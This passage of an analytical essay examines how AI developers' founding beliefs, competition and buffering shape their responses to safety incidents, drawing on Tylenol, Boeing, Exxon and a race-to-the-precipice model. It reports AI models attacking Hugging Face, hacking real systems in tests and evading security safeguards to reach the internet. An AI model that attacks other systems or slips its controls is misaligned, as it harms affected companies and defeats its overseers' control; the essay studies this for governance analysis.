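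Beliefs about purpose also affect who can stop work in practice. In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned. The board had not explained to staff how the dismissal served the mission. Many employees also stood to make a lot of money from a planned sale of their shares, so it is unclear how much they acted on belief and how much on financial interest. The episode does show that a formal right to intervene has little effect if staff think its use is illegitimate.

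A firm's founding beliefs also affect which remedies it accepts. Engineers who believe that better technology solves most problems will accept a new monitoring system more readily than an order to stop building. If they investigate an incident themselves, they may recommend the monitoring system without considering a halt.

A firm's belief in its own carefulness can mislead it. Suppose staff are 95 percent sure that their safety practices are sound, and an incident occurs that is five times as likely if the practices are unsound. They should now be about 79 percent sure. This modest drop is reasonable if their original confidence rested on evidence. A second such incident should bring them down to about 43 percent. But if they treated the first as an exception and went back to 95 percent, the second will again leave them at 79. They can go through any number of incidents this way, responding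 sensibly to each, and never conclude that their practices are unsound.

Some developers also believe they have to stay near the front of the field for safety's sake. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it could not guide the effects of advanced AI on society unless it was at the cutting edge. Anthropic has long described itself as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful developers among the leaders. The argument has some merit, because a developer that others can ignore can't set standards for them.

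The belief that AI is safer in the company's hands than in its rivals' is weak because it depends on the company being more careful than they are, which a serious incident puts in doubt. Someone who holds the belief firmly can also take almost any incident as support for it, because a dangerous model seems more dangerous in somebody else's hands. The belief also makes a long pause look like a risk to the public as well as a loss of revenue, so people who would gain from continuing can argue against pausing in good conscience.

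### Tylenol and the Credo

Johnson & Johnson is the usual business-school example of the good that a founding ideology can do. In 1943 Robert Wood Johnson, a son of one of the founders, wrote the company's one-page Credo, which put its duty to patients, doctors and nurses first and its duty to stockholders last. In the autumn of 1982, somebody put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, the company's best-selling painkiller, and seven people in the Chicago area died after taking them. Within a week Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles nationwide, at a cost of roughly $100 million. It brought Tylenol back in tamper-resistant packaging and regained most of its market share within a year.

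James Burke, the chairman, credited the Credo. He had some reason to, since in the 1970s, well before the crisis, he had called managers together to debate whether the company should live by the priorities in the document or take it off the walls.

But a company with no Credo might well have recalled the capsules too. Investigators concluded that someone had tampered with the bottles after they left the factory, so Johnson & Johnson could recall every capsule without admitting a fault, and the public largely saw it as a second victim. There were also business reasons for the recall. Many customers had already stopped buying Tylenol, and Chicago's mayor had ordered it off the city's shelves, so the bottles were worth much less than a week earlier.

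The harder test came at McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson unit that makes Tylenol. In 2008 customers complained of a musty smell from its pills. McNeil took more than a year to trace the cause and recall most of the affected products, and the US Food and Drug Administration reprimanded it for the delay in January 2010. In 2009, McNeil's contractors had also gone from store to store buying up packets of a faulty painkiller, with instructions to act like ordinary customers and not mention a recall. In April 2010 McNeil recalled more than 40 kinds of children's medicine, about 136 million bottles, some of which contained metal particles. It pleaded guilty to a federal charge in 2015 and paid $25 million.

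The Credo stayed the same throughout, but by 2009 the company had different managers, who may never have argued about it as Burke's had. Johnson & Johnson was also famous for letting its units run themselves, with the Credo as the main thing they shared, so shared belief took the place of central controls, as Meyer described. Once that belief had weakened at McNeil, head office had few controls that would have caught the problem, and in 2010 it began to centralize its oversight of quality.

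An AI incident resembles the McNeil failures more than the poisoning. The cause lies in the company's own process, the early signs are minor and easy for staff to explain away, and a full account embarrasses the people who have to give it. How a developer handled a failure that nobody outside had noticed is therefore better evidence about its ideology than how it handled a widely reported one.

### What the developers wrote down

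OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each founded partly out of dissatisfaction with other AI developers. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, when they worried that Google alone might end up controlling advanced AI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised to stop competing and start helping if a careful, like-minded project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before it did.

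OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and restructured again in October 2025. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose with profit. On paper, OpenAI's version is stricter, because its directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders in decisions about safety and security. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, can also halt the release of a model. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation owned 26 percent of the business at the time of the restructuring and appoints all its directors, and a Foundation committee oversees safety across the company. Critics had opposed the original proposal, but after the attorneys general of California and Delaware won 20 concessions, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement.

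Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted more caution as models grew. They too chose a public benefit corporation, whose stated purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). They added a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five members who would in time choose a majority of the board.

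The founders have also kept considerable power. One special share gives the seven of them 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's share prospectus to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which will take over only once enough of the founders have left. He thinks the trust looks like a competent governance body, but not one built for AI safety. Some research suggests that a company's founding character can survive such a handover. De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, studied a social venture from the inside and traced how features from its founding persisted after the founders left, though findings from one small venture may not apply to a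 company worth over a trillion dollars.

The other three have much weaker legal commitments. DeepMind's founders started it in 2010 as a scientific laboratory and sold it to Google in 2014, on condition that Google set up an ethics board. They spent years unsuccessfully seeking more independence. Google DeepMind's mission is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity", but it belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary for-profit corporation. Meta is also an ordinary for-profit corporation, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes. Its early motto was "Move fast and break things", and in 2025 Zuckerberg set it the goal of bringing "personal superintelligence" to everyone.

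Musk founded xAI in 2023 to "understand the universe". He argued that other developers were training their models to be politically correct, and that an AI devoted to the truth would be safer. Fortune (2025) listed xAI as a public benefit corporation in May 2025, but CNBC later found from Nevada records that the company had given up that status about a year before the listing. SpaceX now owns xAI.

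### What each ideology predicts

If founding beliefs shape responses as described above, these five developers should react differently to similar failures. The table lists the predictions that seem to follow from their documents.

| Developer | Failure most likely to feel like a betrayal | Failure easiest to explain away | Remedy most likely to seem legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Keeping powerful AI for a few | Harm on the way to a widely useful model | Staged release; using models for defense |
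| Anthropic | Harm from its own carelessness | A lapse at a firm more careful than its rivals | More research, testing and disclosure, with pauses too short to cost it its place |
| Google DeepMind | Bad science, or harm to Google's users | Misbehavior in a system the public never used | Internal review and a delayed product |
| Meta | Cutting people off from its products | Harm to a few users among billions | New settings and usage rules |
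| xAI | A model that hides an unpopular truth | Offensive output | Rewritten instructions |

What developers have done fits some of this. OpenAI's June 2026 policy agenda still lists democratization first among its guiding principles. After the Hugging Face attack, the company temporarily held back its next model's abilities, released them in stages, and planned to have its models do most of its own security work. When xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI blamed outdated instructions, including one telling the model not to fear offending politically correct people, and deleted them. In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it produced historically absurd ones, and did not begin restoring the feature until August.

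However, it is easy to match a company's response to its ideology after the fact, and a much simpler theory explains most of these matches: companies choose the remedies that cost them least. Staged release, edited instructions and a delayed feature all fit that description. Ideology helps explain a response only where a company's beliefs and its revenue favor different actions. Disclosure doesn't distinguish the developers well either. Anthropic's ideology predicts that it would admit that its models had hacked real systems during testing, and it did, but so did Meta, whose ideology doesn't predict such an admission.

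### When investors and large staffs arrive

Skeptics think a firm follows its financial interest whenever that conflicts with its founding beliefs. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic because their legal forms differ while their stated aims are nearly the same. If legal form mattered, their conduct should differ too. She finds that all three resolve tensions "in favor of financial interest", and attributes this to the cost of training and running models, which requires each firm to raise money from investors repeatedly.

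The law gives missions little protection. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, so the public it is supposed to benefit cannot. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), experts say that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure whether it is doing good. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Google had no legal duty to keep the "Don't be evil" promise it made to investors when it went public in 2004.

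Most of the skeptics' evidence comes from OpenAI's history. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, the company dropped explicit references to safety from its nonprofit mission statement. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business they are meant to control. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, whom OpenAI appointed on 9 September 2026. The agreement with California's attorney general required another director from outside the business's board by late October. The critics see the appointment as public relations because it came seven weeks after OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. That may be unfair, because OpenAI could have satisfied the agreement by choosing somebody less likely to cause it trouble.

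Skeptics have more trouble explaining why OpenAI, which had filed to go public in June, put the plan on hold in September. Altman said the company wanted to put safety and alignment first (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*). Postponing a public share sale could be a real sacrifice for a company using up $45 billion a year. It could also be prudence, since a prospectus would have exposed OpenAI's finances to investors who were already complaining about them, just after the worst incident in its history. Public evidence doesn't show which reason mattered more.

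Anthropic went ahead with its IPO in November. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Google invested about $10 billion and that Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment and offers to finance the purchases, invested about $1 billion. Both now gain as shareholders as well as suppliers if Anthropic keeps expanding. The founders' votes and the trust prevent such investors from outvoting the company, but they do not remove its need for the investors' money or machines. They also do not prevent the founders from changing their minds. While its founders were still fully in control, Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind.

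Mowshowitz finds a subtler change in the prospectus, which only briefly mentions existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, though this was the founders' main reason for starting the company. The business plan depends on using AI to build better AI, and Anthropic warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Lawyers write prospectuses to limit liability, so the document is poor evidence of what the founders believe. It may be better evidence of what thousands of new employees and shareholders think they have joined. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that investors find out whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target. Employees have at least as much reason to ask, since they would have to carry out the pause.

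## Competitive pressure: what slowing down costs

When a developer stops a training run after an incident, its competitors keep training. In the San Francisco strike, by contrast, the hospitals all lost their surgery at the same time. A developer's customers can move to one of its competitors if they get tired of waiting. Even employees who want to stop may wonder whether stopping would only change who finishes first.

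### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this worry into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

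A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if any team's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are three teams, e is 1, µ is 2, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each team will settle on a safety level of two-thirds. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. Winning is worth 0.67 more to it than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.0033. But the team already had a one in three chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by about 0.0033. The gain and the loss cancel, so no team has a reason to change its safety level (a Nash equilibrium). The chance of disaster is then one in three, and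 all three teams would do better if they all took full precautions.

With no information, the general formula for the safety level is s = µ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams. More rivals lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by making a win more dangerous. A higher µ raises safety because skill then decides the race more than haste does.

Better information makes the race more dangerous. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's formulas.

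| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak also learns that it can win only by taking risks. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. If the leader is too careful, the runner-up can overtake it by being reckless. To prevent this, the leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead divided by e, the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead will therefore choose a safety level of 0.3 and run a 70 percent risk of disaster. Reducing enmity lowers the risk a lot. With five teams and e at 0.5, the three risks in the bottom row fall to 20, 44 and 45 percent.

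Armstrong and colleagues note one exception to the rule that more rivals raise the risk. If teams know only their own capability, and capability matters enough, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances. Frontier developers are probably closer to the table's last column, since they release models every few months and outsiders quickly rank those models.

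The model also suggests why a developer might absorb an incident. The equilibrium depends on the number of rivals, their enmity and how much skill matters, and an incident does not necessarily change any of these. Unless one of them changes, a team that took extra precautions after an incident would be better off dropping them again.

### Where real firms differ

In the model, carelessness doesn't harm a team until it causes a disaster, which ruins everyone equally. Real developers have smaller failures first, and can lose customers over them. A bank that lets AI agents work inside its systems has good reason to avoid a supplier whose agents attack other companies. Some precautions also make a product work better. Commenters in *AI arms race*, an online discussion of the model, raised this point and suggested adding a government regulator. A regulator that could block an unsafe AI model would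 make rushing much less useful.

Second place is also worth more in reality than in the model. Several developers are each earning billions of dollars, so losing the lead for a few months is far from the worst outcome. This should make developers more careful, as lower enmity does in the model.

Other differences make real firms more dangerous than the model's teams. Those teams suffer all the harm from a disaster, whereas much of the harm from a real one would fall on people with no stake in the company. The teams also know exactly how safe they are, which OpenAI's staff did not when they let the hacking test continue in June 2026. The percentages in the table therefore can't be used to estimate the actual risk. The model is more useful for identifying conditions in which a firm has more to lose by pausing, such as a close race between rivals that dislike each other.

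### Car inspectors in New York

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and leaves most of the testing to private garages. Because the state also fixes the price, garages can't compete by charging less, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues examined 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages between 2007 and 2010 to see whether they did.

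About 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles (roughly two city blocks) raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars failed, this means about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The effect was slightly larger, at 0.09 points, after adjusting for the car's age, mileage, model and neighborhood. The first competitor had the largest effect, about three times the average.

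Garages may be close together in places where cars are in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should not matter. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition had almost no effect on results for newer cars, whose test was harder to fake, or for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to shop around. New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Many new garages were struggling to survive, and 40 percent closed within a year.

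These comparisons are strong evidence, but Bennett and colleagues don't call the effect definitely causal, because garages choose where to open. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study with a similar finding for carmakers, which cheated more on emissions where competition was fiercer. But competition doesn't necessarily lead to misconduct. In a theoretical model by Thanassoulis (2022), markets with many small firms resist misconduct if the firms respond to new rivals by specializing, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional reaction.

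The car owner wants the inspector to break the rule, but hardly any of an AI developer's customers want a model that breaks into other people's computers. They do want new models soon and fewer refusals, which a developer can provide by testing less and loosening its filters. The New York study suggests that competition would weaken these precautions gradually, and most at the firms whose customers can most easily switch to a competitor.

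### Boeing between the two crashes

Unlike the garages, which broke rules that protected people they would never meet, Boeing had a known fault in an aircraft that was carrying passengers every day. On 29 October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused the MCAS software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had designed MCAS to act on a single sensor and had left the software out of the pilots' manual.

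Boeing quickly recognized that MCAS had played a part. On 6 November it sent airlines a bulletin that explained how to respond to false readings from the sensor but did not name MCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) made the instructions mandatory the next day. Boeing described MCAS to airlines a few days later and started rewriting the software. Meanwhile, the aircraft kept flying and Boeing kept delivering new ones. When the pilots' union at American Airlines pressed for faster action in late November, Boeing executives said they did not want to rush the fix and get it wrong.

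In December, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or roughly one every three years. The agency let it keep flying because it believed pilots who knew the procedure could manage until the new software arrived. That month, Boeing raised its dividend by 20 percent and authorized up to $20 billion in share buybacks.

The second crash came on 10 March 2019, before the software was ready, and killed all 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. Following the bulletin, the pilots had cut power to the motor that was moving the tail, but they could not then raise the nose by hand. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The United States followed on 13 March and kept it grounded for 20 months.

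Competition clearly influenced the design of the 737 MAX. Boeing launched it in 2011 because Airbus was winning orders with a more efficient jet, and promised airlines that pilots who already flew the 737 would not need simulator training. That promise gave Boeing a reason to say little about new software on the plane. It is harder to blame competition for the decision to keep the MAX flying, because Airbus had a waiting list of several years and few airlines could have switched. Even without a rival, Boeing might have resisted a grounding, which would have stopped deliveries, obliged it to compensate airlines and amounted to admitting a design fault.

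A rough calculation shows that the prospect of financial loss can be a weak deterrent. The 20-month grounding cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, or $1 billion a month. At the same monthly cost, a voluntary grounding from the first crash to the date of the second would have cost about $4.5 billion. That would have made financial sense only if the chance of a second crash in that time was above 22 percent. The FAA's estimate implied a much lower chance, particularly since the fleet was still small. Including lost orders would lower the threshold, but a company that pauses only when it expects to save money by doing so may carry on when most passengers would want it to stop.

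### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, its first, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The third version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dropped that commitment on 24 February.

Anthropic's stated reason is close to the race model. It argued that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

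The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. One is when it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and it will then wait until its own are at least as good. The policy does not commit Anthropic to delay in a close race against a careless rival, where the race model predicts the greatest danger and an unconditional promise would have mattered most. Anthropic acknowledged that the problem it was preparing for had not yet arisen.

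Competition was only part of the explanation. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) also described two problems that a developer with no rivals would have had. It wrote that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that some of the protections it might need were more than any single company could provide. It cited a security standard, meant to stop the most capable government hackers, that the research organization RAND considers impossible to meet at present.

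The same post contains some evidence that one company's rules can affect the others. Within months of Anthropic's first framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones. But publishing a framework is much easier than pausing development, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before anyone could find out whether rivals would have followed.

### Agreeing to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control. They said each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together, but did not call for an immediate pause.

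Many of the signatories were senior, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If people this senior felt unable to slow their own companies, competition must limit what even executives think they can do, although they would also find it a convenient excuse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like developers to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

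Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over computers across the whole internet. He asked every frontier developer to act as though the incident had happened to it, and admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents.

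He proposed that developers give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, that companies and governments in democracies agree on limits, and that those governments then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Such access gives rivals better information, which should make matters worse in the race model, but the teams in that model can't make agreements. Developers that want to slow down together need a way to check that the others have done so, and the information helps with that.

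The other leading developers responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

None of these statements included a measurable commitment. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know they were trying to capture their regulators or influence an election. Berkowitz suggests another motive, that visible restraint might help the companies avoid harsher rules written by others. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) treats the commercial motive as the main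 one, since spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch.

Later in September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). This was discouraging so soon after OpenAI had strengthened its controls. But the company paused again despite acknowledged drawbacks, so it was still willing to stop after the first alarm had passed.

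### Six weeks, or three days

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. He said the company wanted to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. OpenAI had paused for two weeks in the summer after an attack by its own models. If his account is right, Anthropic acted before it was forced to, and perhaps learned from OpenAI's accident.

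Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would erase nearly half of a three-month lead, and a company one month ahead would fall about two weeks behind.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, found a far smaller effect on safety. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about one day for every 17 days of delay. Lifland (2026), who reports the result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

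Both can be true because Amodei was measuring Anthropic's position relative to its rivals, while Lifland was measuring when dangerous capabilities arrive. During the six weeks, Anthropic's researchers can still look for better methods and improve existing models. When pretraining starts in January, it can use whatever they have discovered since November, so the new model should be somewhat better, even though it arrives later. Customers notice the delay, but progress toward dangerous capabilities depends more on the research, which hardly slows down.

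The commercial cost is uncertain for the same reason. If customers switch to a rival in February and stay there, the six-week delay could be expensive. If they come back once the new model is out, Anthropic will lose some sales but keep its competitive position.

Rivals reduce the effect further, because one company's delay can postpone the first dangerous model only until another company builds one. If Anthropic were 90 days ahead and stopped all work for 42, the world would gain 42 days. If it were only 14 days ahead, the same pause would gain the world 14 days and leave Anthropic 28 days behind. A pause by one company therefore hurts it most, and gains the least time, when the race is close.

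Amodei also announced that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The company described this as an experiment. Lifland estimates that if the rule applied throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These delays are longer than those from the six-week pause, because the wait recurs with every new model and slows the research itself. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for legislation, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These figures come from a simulation with wide uncertainty, so the comparison between the measures is more reliable than the exact number of days.

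### Would one company's pause help?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that one company can get others to follow its safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for a company in the lead. He rejects stopping AI development altogether, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

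Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and that this makes everyone else race harder. He considers even Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he thinks getting other companies to match them does little to make up for the faster race. He also wonders whether some recruits praise a safety practice because they think that is what Anthropic wants to hear.

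A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggests, for illustration, an 80 percent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most powerful AI and 60 percent if somebody else does. Suppose Anthropic has a one in three chance of getting there first. The overall chance of a good outcome is then about 67 percent if it stays in the race and 60 percent if it drops out. But if Anthropic's presence makes its rivals hurry, and this cuts the chance of a good outcome when a rival wins from 60 percent to less than 50, Anthropic would do better to drop out. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mostly about the size of that effect, which nobody has measured.

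A short pause is much easier to justify than dropping out of the race. Suppose a six-week pause reduced Anthropic's chance of finishing first from 33 to 30 percent. It would still be worthwhile if the extra safety work raised the chance that Anthropic's own AI goes well from 80 to a little over 82 percent. People who think Anthropic should never quit the race alone can therefore consistently support the pause.

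Lifland welcomes Amodei's measures but doubts that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Amodei, by contrast, treats the American lead as the limit on how far democracies can slow down, since a longer delay would let Chinese projects overtake them.

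Rivals' reactions don't yet settle the argument. Hours after Amodei announced the delay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI's intelligence should exceed people's, but also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, found it comical that the head of one of the largest AI companies would worry about AI's speed. Altman's position is less absurd under the race model, because someone can sincerely want everybody to slow down and still not want to go first.

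It is also uncertain whether Anthropic has given up much. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked if the company might have finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next weeks refining them. A third replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could check more directly by comparing what the company had planned for November with what its computers did. In January, they could also check whether Anthropic has met its new standard or is starting the run because the six weeks are over.

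## Telling real change from buffering

Buffering means changing what outsiders see while protecting the core work from change. Few people can check a developer's claims from the inside, as the evaluators at Anthropic can. Customers, reporters and most officials have only announcements to go on, and a developer can make many of those without changing its daily work.

The idea of buffering comes from James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967). Thompson argued that every organization has a technical core, the work it exists to do, and that this core runs best under steady conditions. A factory keeps spare parts so that a late delivery doesn't stop the assembly line, and a warehouse so that it can keep producing when orders fall. Thompson thought this kind of buffering was sensible. After an incident, a developer's communications staff and lawyers can buffer its researchers in much the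 same way, by answering questions while the researchers continue training models.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how such a gap can become permanent. (This is the sociologist John Meyer, not the Alan Meyer of the hospital study.) They argued that organizations adopt many formal rules because the law, the professions or public opinion expects them to. Following those rules strictly would often interfere with the work, but organizations that rejected them openly would lose support. Organizations therefore keep the rules on paper and let staff work as they see fit, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers protect this arrangement by not checking too closely. In one of the paper's examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

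Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan thought most people in decoupled organizations trust their colleagues and work hard to make things turn out well, and called this confidence "in no way fraudulent". A developer's safety staff could sincerely believe in a review process that no longer affects which models the company releases.

An organization can decouple more easily if outsiders have trouble judging its product. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect each car a factory makes, but that it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. An AI model is closer to the graduate in this respect. Its users can see whether the code it writes runs, but hardly any can tell whether it would attack another company under unusual conditions. We should therefore expect more decoupling in developers' safety work than in the features they sell.

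### Companies that announced buybacks

James Westphal and Edward Zajac measured decoupling in a 2001 study of share buybacks, in which a company returns cash to investors by buying its own shares. In the 1980s and early 1990s, investors pressed large American companies to do this, partly to keep executives from wasting the money. The study found that many companies announced buyback programs but did not carry them out. This was more common when the chief executive had more power over the board and when the company's leaders knew of other firms that had done the same.

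Companies can benefit from announcing changes they never make. A 1998 study found that share prices rose when companies adopted plans tying executive pay to long-term results, even if the companies never put the plans into effect.

Share buybacks are unusually easy to check because the purchases appear in company accounts. Even so, whether a company seems to have followed through depends on when one checks. Clifford Stephens and Michael Weisbach (1998) found that within three years of announcing a buyback, American companies had bought on average between 74 and 82 percent of the shares they announced, while about a tenth had bought less than 5 percent. A company that has bought few shares after six months may just be buying slowly. The AI incidents of summer 2026 are less than six months old, and it is much harder to check whether a developer has kept a promise to test models more carefully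 than whether a company has bought back its shares.

### When buffering is reasonable

Right after an incident, a developer usually doesn't know what caused it. If it changes its training methods on a guess, it may introduce a new fault or destroy the models and records that investigators need. Some complaints rest on a misunderstanding and deserve an answer rather than a new procedure. In these cases it makes sense to keep the core work as it is for a while, or pause the dangerous part without redesigning it.

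Buffering is easier to defend if someone is investigating the incident and reports to a person with the authority to change the core work. Otherwise a company can use uncertainty as an excuse indefinitely, because the facts stay unclear as long as nobody looks into them.

### Exxon after Valdez, BP after Texas City

On 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigated, blamed the captain, who had been drinking. It also blamed Exxon's shipping company for not providing a rested and sufficient crew, and faulted the Coast Guard's traffic control. Exxon could have treated the spill as the captain's failure alone.

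After the Exxon Valdez spill, Exxon first took narrow measures, such as barring employees who had been treated for alcohol or drug abuse from certain safety-critical jobs. In the early 1990s it went much further and introduced the Operations Integrity Management System, 11 sets of requirements covering areas such as risk assessment, training, contractors and accident investigation. The system applied not only to ships but also to refineries, wells and chemical plants, which had not caused the spill.

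The caution could be expensive. In 2006 Exxon abandoned Blackbeard, an extremely deep well in the Gulf of Mexico, because it considered the pressures too dangerous. It had already spent roughly $180 million on the well. Another company later drilled it deeper without a blowout, so Exxon may have been too careful.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board found failures at every level of the company, including years of cost cutting. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker then examined all five of BP's American refineries. It reported in 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that its processes were safe. Preventing slips and falls lowers that rate but doesn't show whether a tower full of fuel will overflow.

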